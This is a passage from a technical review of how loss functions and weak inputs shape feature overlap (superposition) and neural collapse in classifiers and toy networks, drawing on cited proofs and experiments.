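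There is no general formula for the other cases, but Jiang and colleagues proved bounds on the distance. For 100 classes in ten dimensions, their lower bound is about 0.17, more than 80 times the 0.002 possible on a circle. Overlapping classes can therefore stay much farther apart when there are more dimensions.

To test the theory, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, after narrowing its last hidden layer to ten dimensions. At low temperatures, the hidden states for each class gathered around their mean, and the class vectors aligned with these means. The smallest distance between a class vector and the convex hull of the rest approached the best value found by a separate numerical search. Low temperatures were also necessary for high test accuracy. Two other architectures and two other datasets showed the same pattern. One of these datasets consisted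 of face photos, with 10,000 people as the classes and a hidden layer of 512 dimensions.

This result depends on the spherical constraint built into these networks. When Jiang and colleagues used weight decay instead, with 30 classes in two dimensions, they found class means of unequal length and uneven spacing. Cross-entropy therefore favours a softmax code when all vectors have equal length and the temperature is low, but ordinary training need not produce one.

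Squared error has no comparable reward for separating every class. Zhou and colleagues proved that when a network has a bias, moderate weight decay and more than D + 1 classes, the squared-error solutions are the best D-dimensional approximations of a simplex. The nonzero eigenvalues of the simplex's matrix of inner products are equal, so many approximations tie for best. For five classes in a plane, one of them is the regular pentagon. Another is a triangle for three of the classes and zero vectors for the other two, so a classifier could never tell those two apart.

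Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, varying the number of dimensions in the feature layer. With squared error, more and more training images fell on the boundary between classes as the layer narrowed below nine dimensions. Networks trained with cross-entropy performed about equally well at every width.

### Which classes end up close together

In a simplex, every pair of classes is equally far apart, so it doesn't matter which class gets which vector. In most other softmax codes, some pairs are closer than others. If the hidden states are free variables and the classes are equally common, swapping two classes' vectors leaves the loss unchanged, so any advantage of one assignment over another must come from the images and the network.

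Jiang and colleagues looked for such a preference by training a ResNet-18 with two-dimensional features on photos of automobiles, cats, dogs and trucks. The best arrangement is a square, in which each class has two neighbours and one class opposite it. In all five training runs, cat and dog were neighbours. With deer and horses added, the network placed cat next to dog, automobile next to truck, and deer next to horse.

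They then fixed the class vectors and trained only the rest of the network. With cat and dog opposite each other, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the two arrangements that made them neighbours. With six classes, separating the similar pairs gave 86.37%, while two other arrangements gave 91.60% and 91.95%. So similar classes overlap more than dissimilar ones, and forcing them apart makes the classifier less accurate. The classes were equally common, so differences in frequency cannot explain this.

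### Up to twice as many classes as dimensions

In D dimensions, an orthoplex consists of two opposite unit vectors along each of D perpendicular axes. In a plane, these vectors point to the corners of a square. Any two of them are either perpendicular or opposite, so an orthoplex has room for twice as many classes as dimensions without any two classes having a positive dot product.

Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, proved that for D + 2 to 2D classes, the softmax codes are exactly the arrangements with no positive overlap. In this range, the largest possible distance between a class vector and the convex hull of the others is 1, and they showed that an arrangement reaches it if and only if it has no positive overlap.

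- **Sufficient.** If every other vector has a zero or negative inner product with w_k, all of them lie on or beyond the plane (or, in general, the hyperplane) that passes through the origin at right angles to w_k. Their convex hull does too, so it is at least 1 away from w_k.
- **Necessary.** Suppose two vectors are at an angle θ of less than 90 degrees. By Radon's theorem, it is always possible to divide D + 2 or more points in D dimensions into two groups whose convex hulls meet. If the hulls do not meet at the origin, a short calculation shows that some class is closer than 1 to the rest. If they do meet at the origin, take whichever group does not contain the first of the two vectors. Its hull includes the origin, so the convex hull of all the vectors except the first contains the line from the origin to the second. That line passes within sin θ of the first vector, which is less than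 1.

Alcala and colleagues also proved that the best hidden state for each class in this range is the class vector itself. An overlapping arrangement can therefore be optimal for cross-entropy with every wrong logit at zero or below. This resembles the single-feature case of the ReLU toy model, where negative overlaps did no harm.

Several different softmax codes can exist for the same number of classes and dimensions, and the temperature determines which has the lowest loss. The smallest example with two contenders has six classes in four dimensions. One code combines a tetrahedron in three dimensions with a pair of opposite vectors along the fourth. The other consists of two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes. Alcala and colleagues proved that the first kind of code wins when the temperature is low enough and the second when it is high enough. Their formula gives these losses:

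| | Tetrahedron and opposite pair | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular pairs | 8 | 9 |
| Sum of squared overlaps over all 15 pairs | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Loss at τ = 0.2 | 0.0203 | 0.0211 |
| Loss at τ = 1 | 0.937 | 0.936 |

At low temperatures, most of the loss comes from the incorrect classes closest to the correct one. Here those are the perpendicular ones, and the code with the tetrahedron has fewer of them.

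An approximation by Lu and Steinerberger explains the preference at high temperatures. When the logits are small, the part of the loss that depends on the arrangement has two main terms. The larger term is minimised when the class vectors add up to zero, as they do in both codes. The smaller term is the sum of squared overlaps, which is lower for the two triangles. This is the interference sum from the linear toy model, which penalises negative overlaps as well as positive ones. So cross-entropy behaves much like squared error when the logits are small, and begins to tolerate negative overlaps only as the logits grow.

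The difference between the two codes is small at both temperatures. The theorem also applies only to comparisons among softmax codes, and Alcala and colleagues do not determine which arrangements minimise cross-entropy overall at a given temperature.

### Beyond twice as many

With more than 2D classes, some pair of class vectors must have a positive overlap, unless the network gives some classes a zero vector. Alcala and colleagues take this limit from a 1955 theorem by the mathematician Robert Rankin. A short argument shows why it holds:

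1. Take a set of vectors with no positive overlaps, pick one of them, v, and remove from each of the others the part that lies along v.
2. For two vectors u and w, this changes the inner product from u · w to u · w − (u · v)(w · v), with v at length 1. Both factors in the second term are zero or negative, so their product is zero or positive, and subtracting it cannot make the inner product positive.
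3. The remaining vectors now fit in D − 1 dimensions and still have no positive overlaps. Apart from v itself, the only direction lost is the one exactly opposite v.
4. Each dimension can therefore add at most two directions. One dimension has room for two, so D dimensions have room for 2D.

The pentagon is the first case beyond the limit in a plane, and its neighbouring vectors have a positive overlap of cos 72°, or 0.31. The CIFAR-100 experiment had 100 classes in ten dimensions, far beyond the limit of 20. ResNet-18's usual output layer has 1,000 classes, just within its limit of 1,024. Llama 3 8B has a limit of 8,192, far below its vocabulary size.

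Rankin's limit applies under any loss, but a network could avoid it by dropping or merging classes, which cross-entropy penalises.

The softmax codes are mostly unknown when there are more than 2D classes in D dimensions, except when D = 2. Lu and Steinerberger proved that if each hidden state equals its class vector, the vectors that minimise cross-entropy spread evenly over the sphere as the number of classes grows.

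### Assumptions that matter for superposition

In this theory, each class is a feature, and each input contains exactly one feature. The pentagon depends on this extreme input sparsity. If two neighbouring classes are both correct, their vectors add up to a hidden state that gives them the two highest logits. But if the two correct classes have another class between them, the sum points towards that wrong class. With vectors of length 1, the correct classes each get a logit of 0.19 and the wrong class gets 0.62.

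A simplex does not have this problem. In *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) studied inputs with several correct labels, using a loss that sums the cross-entropy for each correct label. They proved, under certain assumptions, that the class means for single labels still form a simplex, and that the mean for a combination of labels is a scaled average of the single-label means. In a simplex, such an average gives every correct label a higher logit than any wrong one. The result covers the case where there are enough dimensions for a simplex, so it does not show how cross-entropy would arrange a larger number of classes when several can be correct at once.

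The theory also treats hidden states as free variables. A real network has to compute them from its inputs, and the experiments with cats and dogs show that the inputs influence the arrangement. A language model also has to use one hidden state for all the ways the same text can continue, so no arrangement of class vectors can bring its loss to zero.

All the classes in these proofs are equally common, strong and important. The proofs can therefore show that cross-entropy favours giving every class its own direction, but not that interference from unimportant inputs is the reason. They also cover only the class vectors and the last hidden state. The class vectors for "dog" and "cat" may overlap whether or not the directions for floppy ears and fur overlap in earlier layers.

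## Does changing only the loss change whether features overlap?

In small networks, changing only the loss can change whether and how features overlap. In a tiny linear network, features overlapped haphazardly with squared error but in a consistent pattern with softmax cross-entropy. The fourth power of the error had a similar effect there, and in a larger network it led to overlap where squared error had left out half the features. Cross-entropy is therefore sufficient for overlap in some settings but not necessary. There are fewer comparisons of full-sized image classifiers, and they provide more evidence about accuracy than about overlap.

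### Four losses on one small network

Linda and Phil trained a linear version of the toy model, with an untied decoder and no bias or ReLU. In each input, exactly z of the T features are 1 and the rest are 0, and the training set contains every such input.

They used two dimensions so that they could draw the feature directions. Three settings had one active feature (T = 3, 4 and 5), and a fourth had two active features out of five. For each setting they trained five networks on each of four losses, for a total of 80 networks. The losses were squared error, fourth-power error, softmax cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy. Binary cross-entropy treats every feature as a separate yes-or-no question. It puts each logit through its own sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and adds up the resulting losses.

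The table gives their results for one active feature.

| Loss | Three features | Four or five features |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern |
| Fourth power | Consistent overlap | Consistent overlap |
| Binary cross-entropy | Consistent overlap | Two features roughly perpendicular, the rest dropped |
| Softmax cross-entropy | Consistent overlap | Consistent overlap, the clearest of the four |

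The T − D proof predicts the squared-error result. Every arrangement that uses both dimensions has the same minimum loss, so the random starting weights determine which one training reaches. Features overlap in many of these arrangements, and Linda and Phil count almost any arrangement as superposition unless its directions are all perpendicular or two of them are identical. But under squared error, two directions often ended up nearly identical, which makes their features almost impossible to tell apart. Some overlap therefore already occurred under squared error, and changing the loss to cross-entropy made training favor arrangements in which every feature can be read.

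When the loss doesn't favor either outcome, other parts of training determine whether features overlap. Linda saw this in an earlier experiment, in which a network had to represent more small circuits than it had neurons. She added noise to the inputs and expected each circuit to use fewer neurons to limit the noise, but still enough to keep the circuits distinguishable. Under squared error, the network instead used close to the minimum number of neurons per circuit and did not keep the circuits distinguishable.

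The fourth-power loss and softmax cross-entropy favour different kinds of overlap. For cross-entropy, the best arrangement of four classes in a plane is a square, which contains two pairs of opposite vectors. If the decoder reads along the same directions, each feature in the square gives a reading of −1 for its opposite. That reading lowers the cross-entropy, but the fourth-power loss penalises −1 as heavily as +1. Accordingly, the networks trained on the fourth-power loss avoided negative overlaps as much as positive ones.

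With two active features, none of the losses gave a clear pattern. That setting is not a valid test of softmax cross-entropy, because the training code picked one of the two active features as the correct class and treated the other as wrong.

These judgements come from drawings of very small networks, with five runs each. They are still the most direct evidence available, because the loss changed while the network and the data stayed the same.

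### Why binary cross-entropy dropped features

Binary cross-entropy also takes the logarithm of a probability, so the logarithm cannot explain why softmax cross-entropy favoured overlap. The obvious remaining difference is the softmax, which divides every exponential by the same sum, so raising one feature's output lowers the probabilities of the others.

To see what the shared sum does, write s for the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the wrong logits. For a correct class t, the two losses on its logit are

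softmax: log(1 + exp(s − z_t))

binary: log(1 + exp(−z_t))

In the softmax version, the correct logit has to exceed s, a threshold that changes with the other logits. In the binary version, the threshold is fixed at zero, and each wrong logit z_k adds log(1 + exp(z_k)) to the loss, so the wrong logits have to be well below zero.

For a regular pentagon with r² = 10, the logits are 10, 3.09, 3.09, −8.09 and −8.09. The correct logit is well above the softmax threshold of 3.78, so the softmax loss is about 0.002. Under binary cross-entropy, the two neighbours at 3.09 count as confident wrong answers, so the loss is about 6.3, and lengthening the vectors increases it. This calculation supports Linda and Phil's suspicion that positive interference was the problem.

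The problem starts at four features because, in two dimensions with no bias, each logit is positive on one side of a line through the origin and negative on the other.

1. T such lines divide the plane into at most 2T sectors, and crossing from one sector into the next changes the sign of one logit.
2. For every answer to be right, each feature's hidden state must lie in a sector where only its own logit is positive. That takes T different sectors.
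3. In the sector directly opposite each of these, all the signs are reversed, so T − 1 logits are positive. Those are another T sectors, which uses up all 2T.
4. The number of positive logits therefore has to alternate between 1 and T − 1 as one goes around the circle, changing by one each time. With three features it alternates between 1 and 2. With four or more, it cannot.

So three features can overlap in a plane and still bring the binary loss arbitrarily close to zero, but four cannot. This argument explains why the networks' behaviour changed between T = 3 and T = 4, but it does not determine which imperfect arrangement is best.

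The result also depends on the network having no bias. With a bias, the lines no longer have to pass through the origin, so a single line can separate any corner of a polygon from the rest. Subtracting 6.5 from every logit of the pentagon lowers the binary loss from 6.3 to about 0.09, and longer vectors with a matching bias bring it close to zero. The shared sum in the softmax gives a network a threshold even without a bias. Linda and Phil's result suggests that the normalisation matters more than the logarithm, but it does not show that features have to compete in a softmax. Training the same network on binary cross-entropy with a bias would show whether features need that competition or only a threshold.

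Larger classifiers with sigmoid outputs have a related limitation. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) studied classifiers that can assign several labels to one input, often out of thousands. When the output layer has fewer dimensions than labels, exponentially many label combinations can never be predicted, and they found such combinations in three widely used datasets. They then built an output layer from a discrete Fourier transform that guarantees every combination of up to k labels can be predicted. It performed as well as an ordinary sigmoid layer with up to 50% fewer trainable parameters. Overlap is thus compatible with separate yes-or-no outputs, but here the researchers had to build a working arrangement into the output layer.

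### The network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons

Linda and Phil's network only has to store features and read them back. A harder task, called computation in superposition, is to compute something new for each feature using fewer neurons than features.

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a network that seemed to do this. It received 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1 and had to output x + ReLU(x) for each, using 50 ReLU neurons and a residual connection, which adds the input to the output. A network that devotes each neuron to one input and ignores the other 50 inputs would have a squared error of 0.083 per feature, because the square of ReLU(x) averages 1/6 over this range and the network makes that error on half the features. The trained network achieved about 0.06, and it treated all 100 inputs alike.

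Jai, Sara and colleagues traced this advantage to an accident of the set-up. The network first embedded the 100 inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and later read them out along the same directions. Because random directions are not exactly perpendicular, the residual connection mixed the inputs slightly, and the neurons could lower the loss by undoing the mixing. The task was equivalent to producing

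y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a fixed matrix of small numbers that mixes the inputs.

They first tested this by varying the size of M. The advantage disappeared when M was zero and initially grew almost in proportion to M's size. They then trained a network with the mixing and continued training without it. The loss immediately rose to the level of the half-ignoring network or above, which ruled out the mixing merely having helped training find a solution that also worked on the clean task. The neurons' directions also lay mostly in the 50 dimensions that M stretches most. The work later appeared as *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. Shi and colleagues point out that its curves come from single runs without error bars, and that the full mechanism remains unexplained.

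The network beat the obvious baseline and spread its weights over all the features, but it did not compute more functions than it had neurons. More generally, a low loss does not establish computation in superposition unless someone also works out how the network achieves that loss.

On the clean task, sharing neurons has no advantage under squared error when one input is active at a time. The outputs for the 100 positive inputs are all combinations of 50 neurons' activity, so the T − D argument applies, and no network of this kind can get a lower error than the one that ignores half of those inputs. When several inputs are active, sharing adds further error because a positive and a negative input partly cancel on a shared neuron. This may be why training tends to give each neuron its own feature.

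### Raising the exponent

A reader of Jai and Sara's post suggested that computation in superposition might need a loss that penalizes outlying errors more heavily. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried this in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and made each of the 100 inputs nonzero with 2% probability. Then they trained the network with ten random seeds, using as the loss the average of the errors after raising each to the power of 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8.

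They measured how evenly each network's error was spread across features by dividing the standard deviation of the features' squared errors by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is 0 if all features have the same error and 1 if half have no error and the other half have equal, nonzero errors.

- With squared error, it was 0.999. The network learned half the features perfectly and ignored the rest.
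- With every exponent above 2, it was between 0.028 and 0.046. The network learned all 100 features about equally well.

Across the ten seeds, the coefficient varied by at most 0.003.

The change just above q = 2 occurs because spreading the error across outputs starts to lower the loss. Suppose the squared errors of n outputs must add up to 1, and the loss is the sum of the errors, each raised to the power q. If one output has all the error, the loss is 1. If all n share it equally, each error is 1/√n and the loss is n^(1 − q/2). At q = 2 this is also 1, whatever n is. For any larger q it is below 1, so spreading the error lowers the loss, while for any smaller q concentrating the error is better. With 50 outputs, sharing the error equally gives a loss of 0.38 at q = 2.5 and 0.02 at q = 4.

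Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then figured out how the network trained with the fourth-power loss works. The weights from the inputs to the neurons cluster around 0.34 and −0.02. Each feature strongly activates a small set of neurons, its codeword, and barely affects the others. Each codeword contains five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights closely match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the matrix that comes nearest to undoing them.

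A swap test supports this description. The test moved the activity that one feature produced onto the codeword neurons of another feature with a codeword of the same length. In every case, the strongest output was then the second feature's. A feature's identity therefore depends on which neurons are active, not on how active each one is.

They also rebuilt the network from a list of codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The table shows how well this and other substitutes performed on the fourth-power loss.

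| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Designed codewords of five neurons, evenly shared, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| The trained network's own codewords | 1.13 |
| Random codewords of five neurons, overlaps not reduced | 1.90 |
| Half the features computed, a constant offset for the rest | about 26 |
| Half the features computed, the rest ignored | about 28 |
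| Random network | about 56 |

The choice of codewords hardly matters, as long as they overlap little and each neuron has a similar load. Features still interfere, because an active feature leaks into the outputs of inactive ones through the neurons they share. The network limits this interference by shrinking all its outputs to about 81% of their true value.

This is probably the closest any of these experiments comes to the "sparse, overlapping features" of the hypothesis, and it involves neither a softmax nor a logarithm. It also shows that more overlap can make activations less sparse. An input with one positive feature activates one neuron or practically none under squared error, but five to seven under the fourth power, although the neurons are still mostly inactive.

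Squared error did produce overlap in Elhage and colleagues' toy models, where a ReLU on the outputs removed negative interference. Here the ReLU comes before the output layer, so it cannot do that. Shi and colleagues add that the earlier models only had to store features, while this one has to compute with them. They caution against generalising from one task to a rule about which losses lead to overlap.

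### The same contrast in 400 networks

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested the contrast more widely by training 400 small networks, varying the loss, the width, the number of features per dimension and the input sparsity.

Their main measure uses the diagonal entries P_ii of the projection from the T − D proof, which they call leverage. An entry near 1 means that a feature has almost a whole dimension to itself, and an entry near 0 means that the layer has practically lost it. They calculate

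R = D / (T(T − D)) × (Σ_i 1/P_ii − T)

R is 1 if every feature has the same share, D/T, and it grows quickly if some features have almost no share. For example, if there are twice as many features as dimensions, and half of the features have about 97% of a dimension each while the other half have 3% each, R is about 16.

Networks trained on squared error had values between 18.6 and 32.3, while those trained on the fourth power had a value of 1.0002. Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features can be active at once before some feature becomes impossible to read reliably with any linear rule, even one with a bias. For squared error, this limit fell to 1. For the fourth power, it rose from 4.5 in the narrowest networks to 10.5 in the widest, which had 400 dimensions. Before training, Borobia and colleagues had predicted 10.8 for the widest networks.

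However, untrained random directions also give values near 1, between 1.0000 and 1.0005. The fourth-power loss therefore does not produce an unusually even arrangement, and its advantage over an untrained one in the number of readable features shrank from 42% to 18% as the networks grew. Squared error has the larger effect, making the arrangement less even than it would be by chance. If random starting directions already overlap in a usable way, a loss such as cross-entropy may only have to avoid destroying that overlap.

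The limits on the number of active features are for the worst case, and all the networks performed one kind of task. The comparison is between losses that raise the error to two different powers, so it supports the claim that the loss can determine whether features overlap, but it does not test cross-entropy.

### Image classifiers

The best comparison of the two losses in a full-sized network is the CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who kept the training settings of an earlier cross-entropy study and replaced only the loss. Squared error worked less well with narrow feature layers than cross-entropy did.

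They also plotted the three-dimensional hidden states of 100 training images per class. The classes were more spread out and easier to separate under cross-entropy than under squared error, which fits the theory. Jiang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that squared error is inferior when classes outnumber dimensions by more than one.

But part of the gap may come from how quickly each loss separates the classes, not only from which arrangement minimizes it. Zhou and colleagues fixed the class vectors in a simplex and examined how each loss changes as a hidden state moves. Squared error changes steeply with the hidden state's length but only slightly with its angle to the correct class vector. Over a large region, cross-entropy changes more with the angle. Since the angle determines which class the network predicts, squared error could be slower to separate the classes even where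 both losses have the same best arrangement.

Rescaling squared error, by setting a larger target for the correct class and giving errors on that class more weight, reduces this problem. In a ResNet-18 trained on 100 classes of photos, increasing either the target or the weight brought the network closer to neural collapse and raised its accuracy. The experiments with narrow layers used squared error without rescaling, so scale could explain part of the difference between the losses there.

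When there is enough room for all the classes, the choice of loss makes much less difference. *Are All Losses Created Equal* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2022) compared cross-entropy with a rescaled squared error, label smoothing and focal loss. Label smoothing is a variant of cross-entropy that moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes, and focal loss is a variant that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. In large networks trained for long enough, all four losses led to nearly the same last-layer features on the training images, apart from a rotation, and to nearly the same test accuracy. The classes therefore overlapped to nearly the same degree under every loss.

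The loss therefore seems to matter most when there are more classes than dimensions, as in the output layer of a language model. However, all of these comparisons used image classifiers, and the one with the narrowest layer had only ten classes.

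## What do weak, unimportant inputs do to the representation?

Interference from weak inputs raises the cross-entropy loss, so on its own it pushes a network to reduce overlap. The extra loss shrinks as predictions become more confident, whereas squared error would penalise the same interference in full. More confident predictions therefore reduce the penalty for overlap without rewarding it. In the experiments closest to a direct test, adding weak inputs or perturbations left networks with fewer usable features.

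### The cost of noise on the logits

When an image classifier sees a dog, many faint features may also be active, such as a slight blur or a dark corner. If their directions overlap with the class vectors, they shift the logits by a small amount ε that varies from image to image. Assume that ε averages zero and has covariance S, a matrix that records how much each logit varies and which logits vary together. For small shifts, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

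L(z + ε) ≈ L(z) + (p − y) · ε + ½ εᵀHε

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The first derivative with respect to z_j is p_j − y_j, so H has p_j(1 − p_j) on its diagonal and −p_j p_k everywhere else, or diag(p) − ppᵀ for short. The middle term averages to zero, which leaves

extra loss ≈ ½ tr[(diag(p) − ppᵀ) S]

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derived the two-class version to explain dropout, a training method that randomly sets some inputs or activations to zero. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, used the matrix above for networks with many classes. They note that it gives most weight to classes whose predicted probability is near neither 0 nor 1. In their language models, other weightings worked less well.

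With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the two logits. If the margin has noise with variance s² and the correct class has probability p, the average loss rises by about ½p(1 − p)s². The increase is 0.045s² at p = 0.9 and 0.005s² at p = 0.99, about nine times less. The average squared error on the margin would rise by exactly s² in both cases, because for a margin z, a target y and zero-mean noise ε, the average of (z + ε − y)² is (z − y)² + s².

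In the pentagon of class vectors with r² = 10, independent noise of variance 1 on each of the five logits adds 5 to the squared error but only about 0.003 to the cross-entropy.

### Why larger logits do not solve the problem

Interference reaches the logits through the same weights as the signal, so doubling the final layer's weights doubles both the margin and the noise on it. A network therefore can't make interference harmless just by enlarging its logits.

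For example, if a margin averages 2 and has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean loss is about 0.18. Multiplying the logits by 4 lowers the loss to 0.06, but multiplying them by 10 only lowers it to 0.09. The noise makes the classifier wrong on 2.3% of inputs at any scale, and the loss on those inputs keeps growing with the logits. The network has to reduce the noise relative to the margin to get the loss much below 0.06.

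Noise also remains harmful relative to the loss that is left. When a prediction is confident, the loss is roughly exp(−margin). Moderate normal noise in the margin, with standard deviation s, multiplies the average loss by exp(s²/2), which has the same effect as subtracting s²/2 from the margin.

The same formula shows which overlaps matter. Suppose each weak feature i has direction v_i and a strength that varies independently with variance σ_i². It shifts the logit of class k in proportion to w_k · v_i, so the extra loss is about

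½ Σ_i σ_i² Var_p(w_k · v_i)

where Var_p is the variance across classes, each weighted by its predicted probability. The network can lower this cost by shortening v_i, or by turning it until it overlaps equally with every plausible class. Neither change requires important features to overlap with one another. Weak features might still end up overlapping among themselves, because keeping them away from the class vectors leaves fewer directions for them. If a weak feature has a nonzero average strength, the average adds a constant shift to the logits, which a bias can cancel.

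Dropout noise also makes this pressure favour features that are sparse in the input. The noise on an input is proportional to the input's strength, so a weight incurs no penalty on examples where its feature is absent. The penalty is also small where the prediction is confident. A rare feature can therefore have a large weight if it makes the prediction confident whenever it appears.

Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 informative features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. On test examples with at least one informative feature active, logistic regression reached 73% accuracy with dropout and 66% with a penalty on the squared weights. This supports the "sparse" part of the hypothesis but not the overlap, because each feature was a separate input with its own weight and the classifier had no feature directions to arrange.

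### Where the approximation fails

The Taylor expansion is reliable only for small shifts. The table compares its estimate of the extra loss with the actual value for two classes and normally distributed noise on the margin.

| Probability of the correct class | Estimate, standard deviation 1 | Actual | Estimate, standard deviation 3 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.113 | 1.13 | 0.70 |
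| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.045 | 0.15 |

Wager and colleagues also found that the estimate tends to be too high near p = 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions. Confidence therefore protects less against strong noise than the formula suggests. At p = 0.99 and a noise standard deviation of 3, the actual increase in loss is more than three times the estimate.

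The approximation can be less accurate under dropout, which may remove a large part of the signal at once. In *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, Helmbold and Long (2014) concluded that the exact penalty for linear classifiers does not fall with confidence in the way the approximation predicts. The penalty stays below ln 2 if the classifier uses only one feature, however large the weight, but usually grows without limit as the weights grow if it uses two. Dropout can therefore favour relying on a single feature over using several. *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) adds that the Taylor series for logistic regression diverges, so including more terms need not improve the estimate.

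The number of active weak inputs matters as much as the strength of each. A hundred independent shifts, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, add up to a shift with a standard deviation of 1, at which the estimate is still fairly good. Nine hundred add up to a standard deviation of 3, at which the estimate can be far too low.

### Features that occur together and features that never do

How much harm an overlap does also depends on whether the two features appear in the same input. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls the interference "alternating" when only one feature is present and "simultaneous" when both are.

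Suppose features A and B are each either absent or present at strength 1, and their directions have an inner product of 0.3. If only B is present, the reading for A is 0.3, and a threshold between 0.3 and 1 lets the network count A as absent. If both are present, the reading for A is 1.3, and the network has to treat this the same as a reading of 1 while still treating 0.3 as 0. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this is much harder for a softmax or a GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

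As features become rarer, simultaneous interference falls faster than alternating interference. If A and B each occur independently in 10% of inputs, exactly one of them is present in 18% of inputs and both are present in 1%. If each occurs in 1% of inputs, the figures are about 2% and 0.01%. The benefit of representing a feature also falls in proportion to its frequency. Relative to that benefit, the harm from alternating interference stays about the same, while the harm from simultaneous interference becomes negligible.

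In a softmax classifier with one correct answer, the classes never occur together, so any interference between them is alternating. The same is true of n-grams, which are sequences of a fixed number of tokens, since only one n-gram of a given length can end at the current token. In the early layers of Pythia, a family of language models, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each responded to many unrelated n-grams. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

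A common but unimportant input, such as a dark background, occurs alongside cats, dogs and trucks, so its feature would often interfere with theirs if they shared directions. Gurnee and colleagues note that toy models tend to reserve overlap for features that seldom occur together. This counts against the proposed route, because it suggests that the most common background features are poor candidates for sharing directions with important ones. Language models offer some support, since features that apply to a whole text, such as whether it is in French, seemed to have neurons of their own. But these features are probably also more useful than a feature for any single phrase, so importance could explain this equally well.

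A single weak input is unlikely to interfere much with other features, but stronger ones can easily mask it. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by 0.31, so a neighbour at full strength produces the same reading as the feature itself at strength 0.31. A neighbour at strength 0.1 adds only 0.03 to the reading.

### A hundred inputs in two dimensions

A short exploratory experiment from 2025 varied the weak inputs while keeping the loss function fixed, an appropriate way to test the hypothesis. Two researchers trained a toy model with 100 inputs, two dimensions, a bias and no ReLU. In every example, one input was the target, with a random strength between 0 and 1. Each of the other 99 was present with probability 0.95, at a random strength between 0 and 0.1. The loss was the squared error on the target's output alone.

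The trained model had a direction for each of the 100 inputs, but it could identify only 31 of them when the researchers switched on one input at a time and checked whether the matching output was the largest. When they trained the model without distractors, it could fairly easily identify more than 50. Mistakes occurred when a neighbouring vector was slightly longer than the correct one.

Each distractor was weak, but their combined effect was substantial. If the 100 directions were evenly spaced and had length 1, the distractors would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.21 to the target's reading, compared with an average of 0.5 for the target itself. The model therefore kept many features distinguishable, although the interference made them harder to tell apart.

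One critic objected that ignoring the inactive outputs makes the task unrealistically easy. A network usually has to store features so that later layers can read them without registering absent features as present, and this loss does not penalise such false readings. The critic's own team had tried similar losses and run into the same problem. One of the experimenters agreed that the setting was entirely different from the original toy models and that selecting only the target made the experiment work, but did not consider this cheating, since real networks might have effective ways of handling a lot of interference.

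Keeping the features apart does not lower this loss. The error on target t depends on the other directions only through Σ w_i · w_t and Σ (w_i · w_t)². Both sums are the same for 100 evenly spaced directions as for 25 copies of each corner of a square, so the two arrangements have the same loss. In the square, however, the 25 inputs that share a direction all produce the same outputs. Much of the separation in the trained model must therefore come from the random starting weights or the course of training.

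The researchers chose the target-only loss partly because cross-entropy uses only the probability of the correct class. But the softmax sum makes that probability depend on every logit, so cross-entropy penalises the merging that the target-only loss allows. The experiment shows that a linear network can have many overlapping directions when the loss does not penalise false readings. It does not show that weak inputs cause the overlap, and adding them reduced the number of features the model could identify.

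### When training drops the weak features

A network can also avoid interference from a weak feature by not representing it. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) found that at the optimum of a toy model, the most important features tend to get their own dimensions, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important aren't represented.

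*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* tested weak features more directly, though it used squared error rather than cross-entropy. Its toy model had a ReLU, 20 dimensions and 100 features. It multiplied 30 strong features by 6 and 70 weak ones by 0.2, so the same relative error added 1/900 as much to the loss for a weak feature as for a strong one. With ordinary training at 88% and 90% sparsity, the model still represented all 100 features.

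The experiment then used adversarial training, in which half the loss came from inputs altered to make the error as large as possible. The model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, which reduced superposition. The perturbations were severe, at roughly five to seven times the full strength of a weak feature, and were not random noise. The result still goes against the proposed route, because weak features overlapped without cross-entropy and training the model to withstand disturbances removed them.

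Networks might also keep overlapping features and suppress the interference later. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) looked for this by perturbing language models' activations and modelling the effect as an L^p norm of the perturbation's components along candidate feature directions. If p is 2, no direction is special. If p is higher, a perturbation along one feature has more effect than an equally large one spread over many. The measured exponent was about 2.3 for directions found by contrasting inputs, which is a modest effect. Nobody knows the models' true features, but such a mechanism would make interference less harmful.

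### Noise and sparse activations

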